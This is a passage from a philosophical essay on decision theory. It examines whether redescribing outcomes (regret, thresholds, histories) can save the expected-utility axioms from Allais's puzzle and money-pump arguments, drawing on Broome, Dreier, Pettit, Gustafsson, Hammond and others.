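Defenders of the axioms can also use the emptiness charge. Gustafsson considers a critic who says that a person with circular preferences can escape his money pump by disliking the outcome of having paid a fee for A when they could have kept A. He replies that without restrictions on such descriptions, the requirements of rationality would be compatible with any sequence of choices. If he is right, someone who uses redescription to escape a money pump needs a limit on it just as much as someone who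 uses it to rescue an axiom.

### An axiom with nothing to apply to

The discussion so far has been about how easy redescription is, because one can always add another detail. Baccelli and Mongin complain that the axiom holds only vacuously in the case of the polite guest, and this complaint would remain even if everyone agreed on the right description.

Baccelli and Mongin make the same complaint about Allais. Once "0 with regret" is an outcome, Allais's choices no longer violate the sure-thing principle, but only because the two risky options now differ on ball 11 and the principle no longer applies. It would also allow the person to choose the safe option both times, or the risky option both times. Baccelli and Mongin think that in a successful defence the principle should require the second choice given the first, so that the apparent counterexample becomes a confirming instance. A rule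 that allowed only sensible additions to an outcome, such as regret, would answer the complaint that redescription is too easy, but the principle would still not apply to these choices.

Baccelli and Mongin also find the story about regret incomplete because it mentions regret only for ball 11. A person who takes the safe option and draws ball 5 has missed out on 500 million and may well regret that too. They therefore add a standard rule. For each ball, regret is the difference in utility between the best prize on offer and the prize the person gets, and the person picks the option with the smallest maximum regret. The maximum is u(500) − u(100) for the safe option and u(100) − u(0) for the risky one. These figures are the same in both choices, so the person gives the same answer both times and doesn't show Allais's pattern.

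Disappointment can produce the pattern. It depends on what the same option would have paid if another ball had come up. The risky option pays 139 million on average in the first choice and only 50 million in the second, so getting nothing is much more disappointing in the first. But if disappointment matters, the effect of a prize under one ball depends on the prizes under the others, and the sure-thing principle fails. One could try to save the principle by including the amount of disappointment in each outcome, but then the two risky options would again differ on ball 11 and the principle would again not apply.

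Baccelli and Mongin conclude that we shouldn't assume every paradox has a redescription that dissolves it. Their warning is fair for redescriptions that must follow from a worked-out theory of some feeling. The function built from a policy always succeeds as a redescription, but it doesn't explain anything.

Their second complaint also affects moving thresholds, though how much depends on the adaptation rule. If the threshold stays at 10 for several offers, the same pairs of result and threshold recur, and the axioms apply to them. Independence then requires an agent that prefers a sure 10 to G to prefer an even chance of 10 to an even chance of G, where both gambles otherwise give nothing. By the earlier figures, the first gamble is worth 0.55 and the second 0.305. If the agent chose the second while its threshold was still 10, it would violate independence even with the threshold included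 in the outcomes.

But if the threshold is a running average, it may take a new value after every result, say 10.5 and then 10.25, and perhaps no pair will ever occur twice. The axioms alone then do not connect the agent's choices at 10.5 with its choices at 10.25. The formula for u connects them, because it counts a result as a success exactly when the result meets the threshold. The defence of such an agent depends on the formula at least as much as on the axioms, and the agent's choices could refute only the formula.

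### Who decides what belongs in the description?

Mamou thinks that Broome's argument fails at step 6. Outcomes must include everything the agent cares about. If we list only the money as the outcome of bets on the colour of a ball, as a textbook might, we therefore assume that the person has no fondness for red balls as such. Mamou calls this assumption the relevance claim. Maurice can say that home, Rome and mountaineering cover everything he cares about, or that he needs four outcomes, but not both. Transitivity applies to his preferences under either description. If three outcomes are enough, his preferences are circular and therefore irrational. If he needs four, his preferences are in order, but we are then assessing a different Maurice with a different problem.

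On this view, moderate Humeanism is a claim about preferences under a description that is already fixed, and it leaves open whether there are rules for choosing that description. Mamou would leave those rules to a separate theory of representation, to be applied before decision theory.

An experiment by Tversky and Daniel Kahneman shows why Mamou wants to keep the two stages apart. A disease threatens to kill 600 people. Most respondents prefer a programme that will save 200 of them to one with a one-third chance of saving all 600. But when the same programmes are described by the number of deaths, most prefer a one-third chance that nobody dies to the certainty that 400 will. The two choices are identical if we count only lives. We can call the respondents inconsistent only if we assume that being saved and not dying are the same thing to them, and the axioms do not supply that assumption.

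This seems right as far as it goes. Once the description is fixed, the axioms rule out a great deal. Logic has a similar limit. Its rules exclude asserting a sentence and its negation together, but they don't determine whether "bank" means the same thing in both.

Richard Jeffrey's decision theory comes close to giving the same answer however the problem is described, because it values an option at the average value of the more specific ways it could come about, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose Maurice values staying at home without cowardice at 10, Rome at 6, mountaineering at 4, and staying at home as a coward at 0. If he doesn't yet know which trip he will be refusing, and thinks both equally likely, staying at home is worth 5, and splitting it into the two cases doesn't change that figure. But once he knows which trip is on offer, staying at home is worth either 10 or 0, and he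 chooses in a circle as before. The theory also doesn't settle whether cowardice should affect the values at all. Mamou concludes that the question of representation arises just as strongly in Jeffrey's theory.

Filipović argues that Mamou's reply only moves the problem to an earlier stage, where the outcomes are described. Herb knows that it matters to him which shares appear beside Fiat, so a description that includes everything relevant to him will contain two Fiats, and his preferences will be transitive. But Herb's interests determine both which outcomes count as different and how he ranks them, so whenever he ranks the same shares in two different places, he has a reason to count them as two outcomes. A separate theory of representation could forbid this, but if it overrode what Herb cares about, it would be the kind of rule that a Humean can't accept. Mamou concedes that an argument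 against Humeanism might still succeed at this earlier stage.

In *The Problem of Reindividuation and Money-Pump Arguments* (2023), Filipović identifies a further drawback. Money-pump arguments concern goods that people can trade, such as shares and trips to Rome, but nobody can sell Maurice a day at home without cowardice. Filipović holds that if the finer description is correct, money-pump arguments no longer show that anyone should obey the axioms. Mamou's supporters must then either accept Broome's conclusion or look for another justification of the axioms.

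But Herb is a weaker example than he first appears. Filipović stipulates that Herb's only objective is a higher return on his investment. If that is true, he doesn't care which shares appear side by side, and his feelings about it get in the way of what he wants. Three outcomes are then enough to describe his problem, and by Mamou's standard he is irrational. If he does care which shares appear together, a higher return is not his only objective, and it is harder to see why a Humean should object to him. What an agent cares about can be a fact about the agent, and a Humean can appeal to this fact without condemning any preference. The axioms then exclude some combinations of concerns and choices, though they still exclude no choices on their own.

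The same goes for the agent that paid two fees to get its gamble back. It made a mistake if it cares only about money, or if it has the preference u(x, a) and knew how its threshold would move, but not if it cares about accepting offers for their own sake. We can't tell from the two trades alone which of these agents it is.

Economists often avoid the question by deciding in advance to describe outcomes as bundles of goods. Schwarz objects that the resulting utility functions often misrepresent people's values. Schwarz considers this approach untenable for anyone who wants to find out what an agent really values, but knows of no good alternative.

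## Rules for when two outcomes count as different

Schwarz would put no real limit on how finely we describe outcomes, and economists who stick to bundles of goods allow hardly any refinement. Several philosophers take a position in between, allowing a redescription only if the difference it adds passes some test. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), Lara Buchak sorted the proposed tests into three kinds. John Broome asks whether the difference would justify a preference, James Dreier asks whether the agent actually has one, and Philip Pettit asks whether the difference involves something the agent wants or wants to avoid.

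An agent's moving threshold can be redescribed as a coherent preference over histories only if a sure 10 under a threshold of 10 counts as a different outcome from a sure 10 under a threshold of 15. Otherwise, no single unchanging utility function fits the agent's choices.

### A difference that justifies a preference

Broome's principle of individuation counts two outcomes as different if and only if they differ in some respect that "makes it rational to have a preference between them". He calls such a difference a justifier. His alternative lets people describe outcomes as finely as they like but adds rational requirements of indifference, which require a person to be indifferent between two outcomes if and only if they do not differ in a justifier. Filipović emphasises that Broome regards the two rules as essentially the same condition.

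The two rules locate the fault in different places, though, which matters for an objection Schwarz makes to Broome and to a similar rule of Gustafsson's. Suppose rationality requires indifference between 10 in old banknotes and 10 in new ones, but someone prefers the new ones and will pay extra for them. The principle of individuation counts these as one outcome, so her utility function can't represent the preference, and paying extra violates expected utility theory. Schwarz finds this description unhelpful, because the person is doing exactly what her desires recommend and only the desire is wrong. Under a requirement of indifference, her utility function can give the new notes a higher value, so her choices maximise expected utility and only the preference is open to criticism. The requirement of indifference therefore seems the better version of Broome's idea.

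Either version needs an account of what counts as a justifier. For Broome, a fact can justify a distinction if it makes an outcome better or worse. Cowardice plausibly makes a day at home worse, so Maurice may distinguish his two ways of staying at home if refusing to go mountaineering really is cowardly. Filipović changes the story so that Maurice would spend the day at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so after turning down real ones. It is hard to say whether feeling silly makes the day worse in the relevant sense without first deciding whether Maurice can reasonably care about it, which is what we wanted the rule to settle. If silliness counts, then Herb's hatred of seeing Fiat shares next to Volkswagen shares seems to count too, since both are unpleasant feelings set off by a particular alternative. Broome would then need a list of permitted feelings.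 If silliness doesn't count, Maurice can fairly ask why he should give up something he values to comply.

Baccelli and Mongin find an ambiguity in the word "rational". On a thin reading, a preference is rational if it fits the person's other preferences and beliefs. On a thick reading, the preference itself needs a justification. To defend Sen's polite guest on the thin reading, we only have to check that the guest's choices fit a wish to be polite. On the thick reading, we have to ask whether politeness was appropriate at that table, and perhaps what justifies politeness as an institution. Most decision theory uses the thin notion, but Broome's rule would exclude very little on that notion, because a wish to avoid certain pairs of shares fits Herb's choices.

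Dreier raises a different objection, which Baccelli and Mongin endorse: a good reason for a pattern of choices may exist without being the agent's reason. Politeness would justify the choices of Sen's guest, but a guest who was not paying attention could make the same choices, and they would still be muddled. Baccelli and Mongin therefore limit Broome's rule to cases where it is impractical to find out what moved someone and an obvious sensible reason would explain the choices. In those cases, we can charitably assume that the person had that reason. For example, if a woman declines tea once her host has also offered cocaine, we can assume she had the obvious reason without asking her.

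### What the agent actually prefers

Dreier's rule, in Buchak's formulation, counts two outcomes as different if and only if the agent actually prefers one to the other. The preference need not be sensible, so a follower of Hume can accept the rule. As Mamou quotes him, Dreier would ask Maurice whether he prefers mountaineering to staying home because he cares how that choice relates to the particular alternative. If Maurice doesn't care, or hadn't noticed that his preferences were circular, they are irrational.

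This requires Maurice to have preferences he could never act on, such as a preference between going mountaineering and staying at home after turning down only Rome. Dreier calls such preferences non-practical. In Broome's argument, Maurice could fill them in however he liked. Dreier replies that they are facts about Maurice, which he can discover by imagining the choice.

By transitivity, Maurice must rank home without cowardice above mountaineering, because he ranks Rome between them. He can ask himself what he would do if there were nothing cowardly about staying at home. If he would still rather go mountaineering, his preferences are intransitive even when home with cowardice and home without it count as different outcomes. Filipović accepts that people can have and know such hypothetical preferences, and points out that Savage's theory already uses something like them, since it includes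 acts that lead to the same outcome whatever happens, which people can rarely perform.

Mamou gives two counterexamples to the test. Mauricette makes the same choices as Maurice. She prefers mountaineering to staying at home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. But going to Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick, so she prefers home to Rome. We have no reason to think she would prefer "home, having turned down Rome" to mountaineering, so she fails the test that Maurice passes, although her preferences seem just as reasonable. Alanis is like Mauricette, except that her relief at not being homesick in Rome matters more to her than skiing. She therefore prefers "home, having turned down Rome" to mountaineering and passes the test. Mamou thinks she passes for the wrong reason, because her circular choices come from the relation between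 Rome and home, while the test compares home and mountaineering. Mamou concludes that passing the test is neither necessary nor sufficient for the preferences to be justified.

I don't think these cases reach the rule itself, only a version of the test that always splits the same option.

Mauricette distinguishes two trips to Rome, one with homesickness and one without. She ranks Rome without homesickness first, then mountaineering, then home, and Rome with homesickness last. The relevant comparison for her is between Rome without homesickness and staying at home, and she would presumably prefer Rome. Alanis also distinguishes two ways of staying at home, which makes five outcomes, but her preferences among the five are consistent.

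Mamou anticipates this reply and objects that an agent would then have to check every such comparison before it could claim to be rational. This would be especially hard for an agent whose threshold is a running average, since almost every result creates a new threshold and a new set of comparisons. Filipović worries that the test is too easy. Herb can naturally prefer "Fiat next to Renault" to Volkswagen, so he passes, and his choices look as circular as before.

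Evidence is also a problem. Baccelli and Mongin say an observer would have to establish both that the agent distinguishes the outcomes as the theorist does and that the agent ranks them as the theorist supposes. A guest might meet the first condition but not the second, by knowing what politeness requires and ignoring it. Dreier suggests asking the agent, which works well enough in the cake example. But someone facing Allais's choices may never have thought of the two zero payoffs as separate outcomes. They might say that they would have regretted taking the risk, but anticipated regret can affect a choice in several ways, and not all of them make regret part of the outcome. Baccelli and Mongin doubt that experiments would do much better than questions, but they would still choose Dreier's rule if they had to pick one of the three.

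### Properties the agent wants

Pettit (1991), in *Decision Theory and Folk Psychology*, holds that people want or avoid a prospect because of its properties. Mamou illustrates the view with John, who would like to go to the cinema tonight but would disappoint his mother by going, so the evening out has one property that attracts him and another that puts him off. Pettit holds that decision theory, which starts from attitudes to whole prospects, needs help from ordinary psychology to tell when two prospects are the same. In Buchak's formulation, the resulting rule is that outcomes are different if and only if they differ in properties that the agent desires or wants to avoid.

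Baccelli and Mongin question whether Pettit's rule is separate from Dreier's. People's preferences are based on the properties they want, so the two rules should produce the same descriptions. They usually will, but not when the properties offset each other. Under the function u(x, a), a result of 10 that meets a threshold of 10 is worth 1.10, and so is a result of 110 that misses a threshold of 115. The agent has no preference between them, so Dreier's rule, taken literally, treats them as one outcome. Pettit's rule treats them as different, which is more natural, although the agent's choices are the same under either rule.

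The harder problem is that almost anything can be a property. For example, Herb dislikes the property of being on offer next to Volkswagen. Filipović shows that banning properties that consist only in a relation to the alternatives would not be enough. Herb could believe that Italian shares will do worse than German ones because Italy was subordinate to Germany in the Second World War. Being Italian is not a relation to an alternative, yet it affects Herb's ranking only when a German share is on offer. A wider ban on relational properties would also exclude success, since meeting a threshold is a relation between a result and a standard.

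Pettit's appeal to ordinary psychology helps somewhat here, since we normally attribute a desire to people when it explains a range of things they do. A guest who cares about politeness will probably also hold doors open and let others speak. If the only evidence for a desire is the one cycle it would excuse, we have little reason to believe in it. Mamou finds Pettit's reliance on ordinary psychology poorly supported, but anyone who lets the agent's own concerns decide whether two outcomes count as different seems to need some such standard of evidence.

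### Too many utility functions, or none

Buchak argues that redescription faces a dilemma. If outcomes can be as specific as we like, we can attribute almost any utility function to an agent, but if we limit how specific they can be, there may be no utility function that fits.

Richard Pettigrew sets out the first half in *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014). Suppose an outcome includes the option that produced it, so that "22 from G" can only come from G, a gamble that pays 22 or nothing. We observe that an agent prefers a sure 10 to G, and we give the sure 10 a value of 1 and G a value of 0.5. Any probabilities and utilities for G's two results fit these values if they give G an expected utility of 0.5. At even odds, winning 22 could be worth 1 and winning nothing 0. The values could also be reversed, so that the agent hopes to lose. Or the agent could be 90 per cent sure of winning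 and value both results at 0.5. We also can't infer anything about a different gamble with the same prizes, because 22 from that gamble is a different outcome. Buchak calls this belief and desire proliferation. It prevents us from predicting new choices from old ones, or inferring what someone believes and wants from what they do.

The obvious remedy, grouping outcomes together, leads to the other half of the dilemma. Suppose we record only the size of a prize and whether it was certain or came from a gamble. This is enough for Allais's original choices, because a certain 100 million can now be worth more than 100 million won by luck. But suppose the first choice is changed so that ball 100 pays nothing under either option. A cautious person might still choose the safer option there and the riskier option in the second choice. Every prize now comes from a gamble, so no utility function fits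 both preferences, just as none fit Allais's original pair when outcomes were only sums of money. A finer grouping would accommodate this person, but each refinement brings back some of the original freedom.

Pettigrew avoids the problem by keeping the specific outcomes and restricting the utility function instead. In Buchak's theory, each person has a risk function r, which converts the probability of getting at least a given prize into a weight. For a cautious person it might be r(p) = p². Pettigrew takes the value of a prize received for certain and multiplies it by a factor that depends on the prize's place in the gamble. For the better prize in G, the factor is r(½) ÷ ½, or 0.5. For the worse prize it is (1 − r(½)) ÷ ½, or 1.5. If a prize received for certain is worth its amount in money, G is worth ½ × 0.5 × 22 + ½ × 1.5 × 0 = 5.5, half of its average payout.

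The cautious person now maximises expected utility over these specific outcomes. Pettigrew shows that if a person's preferences satisfy Buchak's axioms, only one set of probabilities and one utility function of this form fit them, apart from the choice of zero and unit. So very specific outcomes are not a problem as long as a formula connects their values, as u(x, a) does for threshold-indexed outcomes.

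Buchak also objects that decision theory is about choosing means to ends, and that including the act in the outcome mixes the two. Pettigrew answers with an example based on Bernard Williams, in which a person can refuse to shoot a prisoner whom a firing squad will shoot anyway. The person can rationally think the death worse if they do the killing themselves, so people can care about how an outcome comes about. A threshold is not an act, but a version of Buchak's objection applies to it. The acceptance price in Simon's appendix is only a means of getting a good price for the house, and a seller who counts meeting it as a further benefit mistakes the means for the end. Whether a threshold belongs in the outcome therefore depends on whether it is only a means to something else.

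### Rent, disappointment and a number

Three agents all treat 10 as enough when their threshold is 10, and as too little when it is 15. The first is a tenant whose rent depends on past earnings and rises from 10 to 15 after good months. The second is a person who gets used to good results and feels disappointed by anything less. The third is an agent whose threshold is only a number that a spreadsheet updates after each result. This agent may or may not care about reaching the number, so the third example covers two cases.

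| What the threshold tracks | Broome: would a preference be justified? | Dreier: does the agent have a preference? | Pettit: does a desired property differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent owed | Yes | Yes, if the tenant cares about the home | Yes, if the tenant cares about the home |
| Felt disappointment | Disputed | Yes, if the agent would rather avoid it | Yes, if the agent would rather avoid it |
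| A number the agent doesn't care about | No | No | No |
| A number the agent wants to reach | Only if reaching it is worthwhile | Yes | Yes |

The tenant's case is easy because 10 pays the rent in one month and leaves the tenant in arrears in the other. We can describe the outcomes as "10 and the rent paid" and "10 and in arrears" without mentioning the threshold. The rules would disagree only about a tenant who didn't mind being evicted. Broome's rule would still count the outcomes as different for this tenant, because it would be reasonable to prefer one to the other, but Dreier's and Pettit's would not.

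Disappointment raises the same dispute as feeling silly. An unpleasant evening is worse than a pleasant one, whether or not the feeling is sensible, so disappointment seems to be a justifier. But Broome elsewhere denies that an outcome becomes less good just because a comparison brings different considerations to mind. He could say that 10 is as good as before and that the person is merely comparing it with 15. Even if the feeling does count, it doesn't justify the function u(x, a). Most people who had hoped for 15 would be less disappointed by 14 than by 0, but u assigns the two almost the same value.

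In the spreadsheet case, the rules agree as long as the agent doesn't care about the number. A purchasing clerk might reject a price because the spreadsheet shows it in red, but admit that the colour makes no difference to how good the purchase is. The rules then count the purchase as the same outcome whatever the colour, so trading back and forth as the colour changes is a mistake. A runner's personal best is also just a number left by past results, but the runner cares about beating it. Dreier's and Pettit's rules therefore count the same finishing time as a different outcome before and after the record improves. Broome's rule gives the same answer only if beating one's own record is a real achievement. That is plausible for running, but much less plausible for someone who wants each month's phone bill to contain more sevens than the last.

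Two agents could therefore make identical trades and only one of them be rational. Filipović sees this as a general drawback of outside standards such as Broome's. The same preferences, held for the same reasons, may be rational in one setting and irrational in another, because what counts as cowardice or achievement varies. Filipović suggests that we instead stop splitting outcomes and accept that requirements such as transitivity apply only in some domains. A firm trading for profit would have to keep its preferences over sums of money transitive, but a person choosing how to spend a weekend might not have to. This keeps the axioms strong where they apply, but it requires a separate argument about where they apply.

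### Choosing between thresholds

Dreier's and Pettit's rules depend on what the agent cares about, and its ordinary choices reveal little about that. An agent has only one threshold at a time. In the trader example, no plan leads to a sure 10 under a threshold of 10, because accepting the sure sum raises the threshold. So the preference that would settle the question, between a sure 10 under one threshold and a sure 10 under the other, looks non-practical, like Maurice's preference between mountaineering and staying home without having refused to go mountaineering.

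But Maurice's choice is logically impossible to offer, whereas the agent's is ruled out only by the adaptation rule. The tenant could choose between two leases, and someone could edit the clerk's spreadsheet. Even when nobody can change the threshold directly, the order of results can change it.

An agent might start with a threshold of 10 and average its threshold with each new result. Suppose it can get either 10 and then 20, or 20 and then 10, with nothing to follow. It gets the 20 under a threshold of 10 either way, but getting the 20 first raises the threshold to 15 before it gets the 10. If the values of the two results are added together, the choice depends only on how the agent values a 10 under a threshold of 10 compared with a threshold of 15.

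An agent with the fixed preference u again prefers the rising order, which it scores at 2.30 against 1.30 for the other, so it should be willing to pay to receive the smaller sum first. On the changing-preference reading, the agent judges both orders by its present threshold of 10, scores each at 2.30, and has no reason to pay. Under Dreier's rule, a sure 10 is then a single outcome for this agent, so its defenders can't explain its trades by treating a sure 10 as two different outcomes.

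Someone who likes to save the best for last would also choose to receive the 10 first. Starting the agent with a threshold of 0 separates the two explanations. If the 20 comes first, the threshold rises only to 10, and the later 10 still meets it. An agent that follows u should then be indifferent to the order, while someone who likes to save the best for last should still want the 10 first.

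## Whether an agent that cares about histories can still be money-pumped

Foresight has so far protected the agent in the trader example, whether its preferences changed with its threshold or it had one fixed preference over pairs of result and threshold. But Gustafsson describes a money pump that works even on agents who foresee every offer. He also argues that they can't escape it by caring about how they acquired what they have, which is the kind of thing an agent with a preference over histories cares about.

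### A fee to be left alone

The academic with the three contracts still prefers the assistant professorship to the full one, the associate to the assistant, and the full to the associate. This time the dean announces every offer in advance. The academic already has the full professorship and can pay $20 to keep it and end the meeting. If the academic doesn't pay, the dean will offer a free swap for the associate professorship, and accepting also ends the meeting. If the academic refuses, the dean will make a final offer of a free swap for the assistant professorship. Gustafsson calls a series of offers with this structure the Upfront Money Pump.

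The academic reasons backwards from the last offer, where they would take the assistant professorship. If they turned down the associate professorship, they would then end up as an assistant professor, which they like less, so they would accept the associate post. If they refused to pay the $20, they would end up as an associate professor. They prefer the full professorship to that, even at a cost of $20, so they pay. Saying no three times would have left them with the full professorship and the $20.

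In the simple pump, foresight kept the academic from trading in a circle, but here it causes the loss, because the academic can see that they would trade away the free professorship when the later offers came. If the academic's preferences stay the same when a little money is added to each option, Gustafsson can lengthen the series until the payment exceeds $1 million.

Critics of backward induction object that it often relies on people to choose well after they have made a mistake. Someone who has just done something irrational has less reason to trust their next choice. An earlier pump, in which the dean repeats offers that the academic rejects, has this weakness. The Upfront Money Pump avoids it because every choice that backward induction recommends ends the meeting. If the academic reached the last offer without having made a mistake, they would take the assistant professorship. But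 they would have known this when they turned down the associate one, so turning it down would have been a mistake after all. The same reasoning shows that refusing to pay was a mistake. The argument only has to assume that people stay rational, and trust themselves to, until they make a mistake.

The academic might object that paying was the best available choice, since no later self would have kept the full professorship for free. Gustafsson agrees, but he is criticizing the circular preferences, which prevented the academic from keeping the professorship for free.

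### Minding what one could have kept

The academic could also try the earlier escape of treating "the full professorship minus $20, when I could have kept it for free" as a separate outcome and ranking it below the associate professorship. They can then refuse to pay and accept the associate post without being exploited.

Gustafsson's own rule, the Principle of Individuation by Rational Indifference, treats two final outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires a person to be indifferent between them. Like Broome's rule, it depends on a prior view of which preferences are reasonable. Gustafsson thinks Maurice can reasonably care about being a coward but not about which trip he turned down, so "home, when the only alternative was Rome" becomes "home, without being a coward". Someone could offer Maurice a choice between this outcome and mountaineering. If his preferences are still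 circular under this description, he is open to the Upfront Money Pump.

The academic's grievance has to pass the same test, and Gustafsson thinks it fails. He relies on a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability. A decision tree is a diagram of the choices and chance events a person may face, and under this principle, whether a choice is rational at some point in the tree depends only on what the person can still reach from there. In the simple pump, the academic finally chooses between the associate professorship and the full one at a price. By then, nobody is offering the full professorship for free. The lost chance to keep it is a sunk cost, and Gustafsson holds that it is irrational to care about a sunk cost for its own sake. If you like having money, it is still irrational to pay for something you can keep for free, but it need not be irrational to pay once you can no longer get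 it for free.

Gustafsson also has an answer for the Upfront Money Pump, which this reply seems not to cover because the academic pays at the very start, before any cost has been sunk. Once the academic has refused to pay, the dean can no longer exploit anyone, so a dislike of exploitation no longer affects the academic's choice. The academic would accept the associate professorship for the usual reasons. Since the academic can predict this at the start, keeping the full professorship for free was never a real prospect, and it makes no more sense to regret losing it in advance than afterwards.

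This goes well beyond the four axioms. Gustafsson acknowledges that he is restricting what people may rationally prefer, and that a purely formal decision theory would not. A follower of Hume will probably reject this restriction. Someone could also accept that people shouldn't care about sunk costs but doubt that the argument applies to every kind of history.

### What a threshold remembers

"I could have kept it for free" refers to an option that the academic gave up. The threshold in the trader example instead depends on what the agent has received, regardless of what it has turned down.

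An agent that ranks pairs by u(x, a) doesn't break Decision-Tree Separability either. The threshold is part of the outcome at the end of each branch, so the agent can choose by looking only at the outcomes it can still reach. If we change the prize on a branch the agent has already passed, but leave the agent's threshold alone, its next choice by u will be the same. The academic who hates having been exploited may choose differently after such a change, because the change can turn a bad bargain into an exploitative one.

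Other adaptation rules would fare worse. A house seller might set her threshold at the highest offer she has refused. If she turned down $18,000 in May, she will reject $17,000 in June. That may be sensible if she learned something about the market from the May offer. But if she has since learned that the May buyer was eccentric and that she won't find another like them, she is rejecting $17,000 only because she could once have had more, and Gustafsson's argument applies fully to her.

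Gustafsson's argument also has a more general form. When he discusses people who stick to a plan because they made it, he asks why an earlier decision should, by itself, matter now. One can also ask why it should matter today that last month brought in 20. The tenant can answer that the rent has gone up, and the person who has become used to good results can answer that they will be disappointed later. These are present and future effects of the past, and ignoring sunk costs doesn't mean ignoring them. An agent that just wants to reach the number in a spreadsheet can only answer that it wants to. Gustafsson would probably require this agent to be indifferent, and so would treat a sure 10 as the same outcome under either number.

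Robert Bass rejects the doctrine behind this. He argues in *Sunk Costs* that if it is always irrational to treat a past cost as a reason, then other common and uncontroversial practices are irrational too, and that no satisfactory line separates the two. Repaying a favour to someone you will never meet again may be one such practice, since the favour is in the past and repaying it brings no further benefit. If gratitude is reasonable, a flat ban on caring about the past is too strong, and Gustafsson needs a reason to object to the spreadsheet number in particular.

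### Risks already borne and plans already made

Decision theorists have argued for decades about whether a rational person may let past events influence a choice in this way. Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* retells an example that the economist Peter Hammond gave in 1976. Someone is considering an addictive drug. Taking it for a while and then stopping would be best, never taking it would be next best, and becoming an addict would be worst. But once this person has started, addiction will make continuing seem better than stopping.

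The agent in the trader example has the same preference structure. Initially, it ranks keeping the sure 10 first, G second and swapping back last, but once its threshold has risen, it would rather swap back. There are three standard ways to choose in such cases.

| Way of choosing | The potential addict | The agent with a moving threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic: follow whatever looks best now | Starts, and becomes an addict | Pays both fees and ends with G minus 2 |
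| Sophisticated: rule out plans you won't carry out | Never starts | Keeps G |
| Resolute: adopt the best plan and stick to it | Starts, then stops | Takes the sure 10 and keeps it |

Hammond came to regard a willingness to ignore the past as the foundation of expected utility theory. *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (Grilo, 2026) summarises Hammond's 1988 theorem in plain language, and Hammond approved the summary. Suppose that only consequences matter to an agent, that it treats the remaining part of a decision tree as it would treat that part on its own, and that this holds for every finite tree. Its behaviour must then fit a complete and transitive ranking that satisfies independence. If small changes in the probabilities also never cause a sudden change in which choices are acceptable, the agent maximises expected utility.

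The violations of independence that people find most tempting come from Allais's puzzle, which Howard Raiffa turned into a two-stage choice. At 9:00, a person will draw a ball from an urn containing 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. If the ball is orange, they receive a fixed prize. If it is white, they choose at 9:05 between a sure $1 million and a gamble with a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. At 8:55, they must announce which they would choose.

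Suppose an orange ball pays $1 million. A person with Allais's preferences will announce that they will take the sure million, because it guarantees them a fortune. If an orange ball pays nothing, they will announce the gamble. But once they have drawn a white ball, they can no longer win the prize for an orange one, so they face the same choice in both versions. If they consider only the outcomes that are still possible, they must choose the same option both times, which contradicts what they announced in one of the versions.

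Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, defends such people. As Lotito explains the argument, a risk someone has already run is gone in the sense that they have "consumed" it, but it is still relevant. So at 9:05 the person should still evaluate the whole original lottery, including the 89 per cent chance of an orange ball, and compare the versions of it that their choice can still bring about. This leads them to do what they announced at 8:55, so they carry out their plan even though their preferences violate independence.

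The philosopher Edward McClennen reached a similar position by splitting Hammond's principle into separate conditions and rejecting one of them, separability. Separability requires people to choose at any point as they would if they were facing the remaining choices for the first time. A resolute person instead chooses the best plan at the start and carries it out, even if they would choose differently without the plan.

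Gustafsson objects that a final outcome should already include everything a person cares about, so someone who prefers to abandon a plan has no other concern that could justify following it. At 9:05, following the plan no longer achieves their ends, even though it may have been the best way to get what they wanted when they made it.

For the agent with a moving threshold, each side is right about some cases. A resolute agent does very well by its original standard, since it gets the sure 10 and pays only one fee, but it has to keep a result it now counts as a failure. If the threshold rose only out of habit, the agent might reasonably let the earlier standard prevail, but if it rose because the agent's rent went up, sticking to the plan means falling behind on the rent.

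Redescription differs from Machina's approach, which leaves the prizes as sums of money and lets past risks affect how people evaluate them. The defender of u(x, a) instead puts the relevant part of the past into the outcome, so the agent needs to consider only what lies ahead. Writers use "consequentialism" for two ideas that are easy to confuse here. Hill (2018) uses it in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity* to mean ignoring sunk costs or the history of the decision when choosing. But in Hammond's theory, anything that ought to affect a decision, even regret or a sunk cost, belongs in the description of the consequence. A preference over histories is compatible with Hammond's version.

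Including thresholds in the consequences creates a difficulty for Hammond's proof, which requires the agent to have an answer for every tree one could build from those consequences. Some of these trees offer a sure 10 under a threshold of 10 at a point where the agent's adaptation rule has already raised its threshold to 15. Gustafsson similarly concedes that his pumps make a substantial assumption, namely that the outcomes can occur in the required order. The defender of u can accept this limitation, because an agent with the preference u satisfies the axioms anyway. But it weakens the claim that every rational agent must satisfy them, since an agent could reply that it will never face the trees in the proof.

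### Paying to block an offer

A small change to the trader example separates an agent with changing preferences from one with a fixed preference over pairs. Suppose the sure asset is worth 12 instead of 11. The agent starts with G and a threshold of 10, and the trader still charges 1 for the swap. The swap leaves the agent with 11 and raises its threshold to 15. The trader will then offer to swap back for another 1, but this time the agent can pay an extra 1 at the start, along with the swap fee, to prevent that offer.

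| Plan | Final holding | Value by the starting threshold | Value by u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline the swap | G | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Swap and pay for the block | A sure 10 | 1.10 | 0.10 |
| Swap, don't block, refuse to swap back | A sure 11 | 1.11 | 0.11 |
| Swap, don't block, swap back | G minus 2 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

An agent with changing preferences would most like to end up with the sure 11. But it knows that once its threshold has risen, it will value G minus 2 at 0.59 and a sure 11 at 0.11, so without the block it expects to end up with G minus 2. It therefore pays 1 for the block, because that gives it a sure 10, worth 1.10 by its present threshold. Yet it could have refused the offer for free and kept the sure 11, which is better than a sure 10 under either threshold.

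An agent with the fixed preference u declines the swap. Under u, the sure sum will count as a failure by the time it arrives, with or without the block, so G is the best of the four. If we instead judge the final holding by the threshold in force when the agent first secured it, as in the earlier alternative, the agent takes the sure 11 and refuses to swap back. In either case, it doesn't pay for the block.

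The loss in this example isn't a money pump by Gustafsson's definition. He counts people as exploited only if they pay for something they would have kept by turning down every offer, and turning down every offer here leaves the agent with G. He has a reason not to count every missed gain as exploitation. Someone might offer you a dollar, then another, and so on forever, but take everything back and charge you a fee if you never stop. Wherever you stop, you could have had more, but that doesn't make it irrational to want money.

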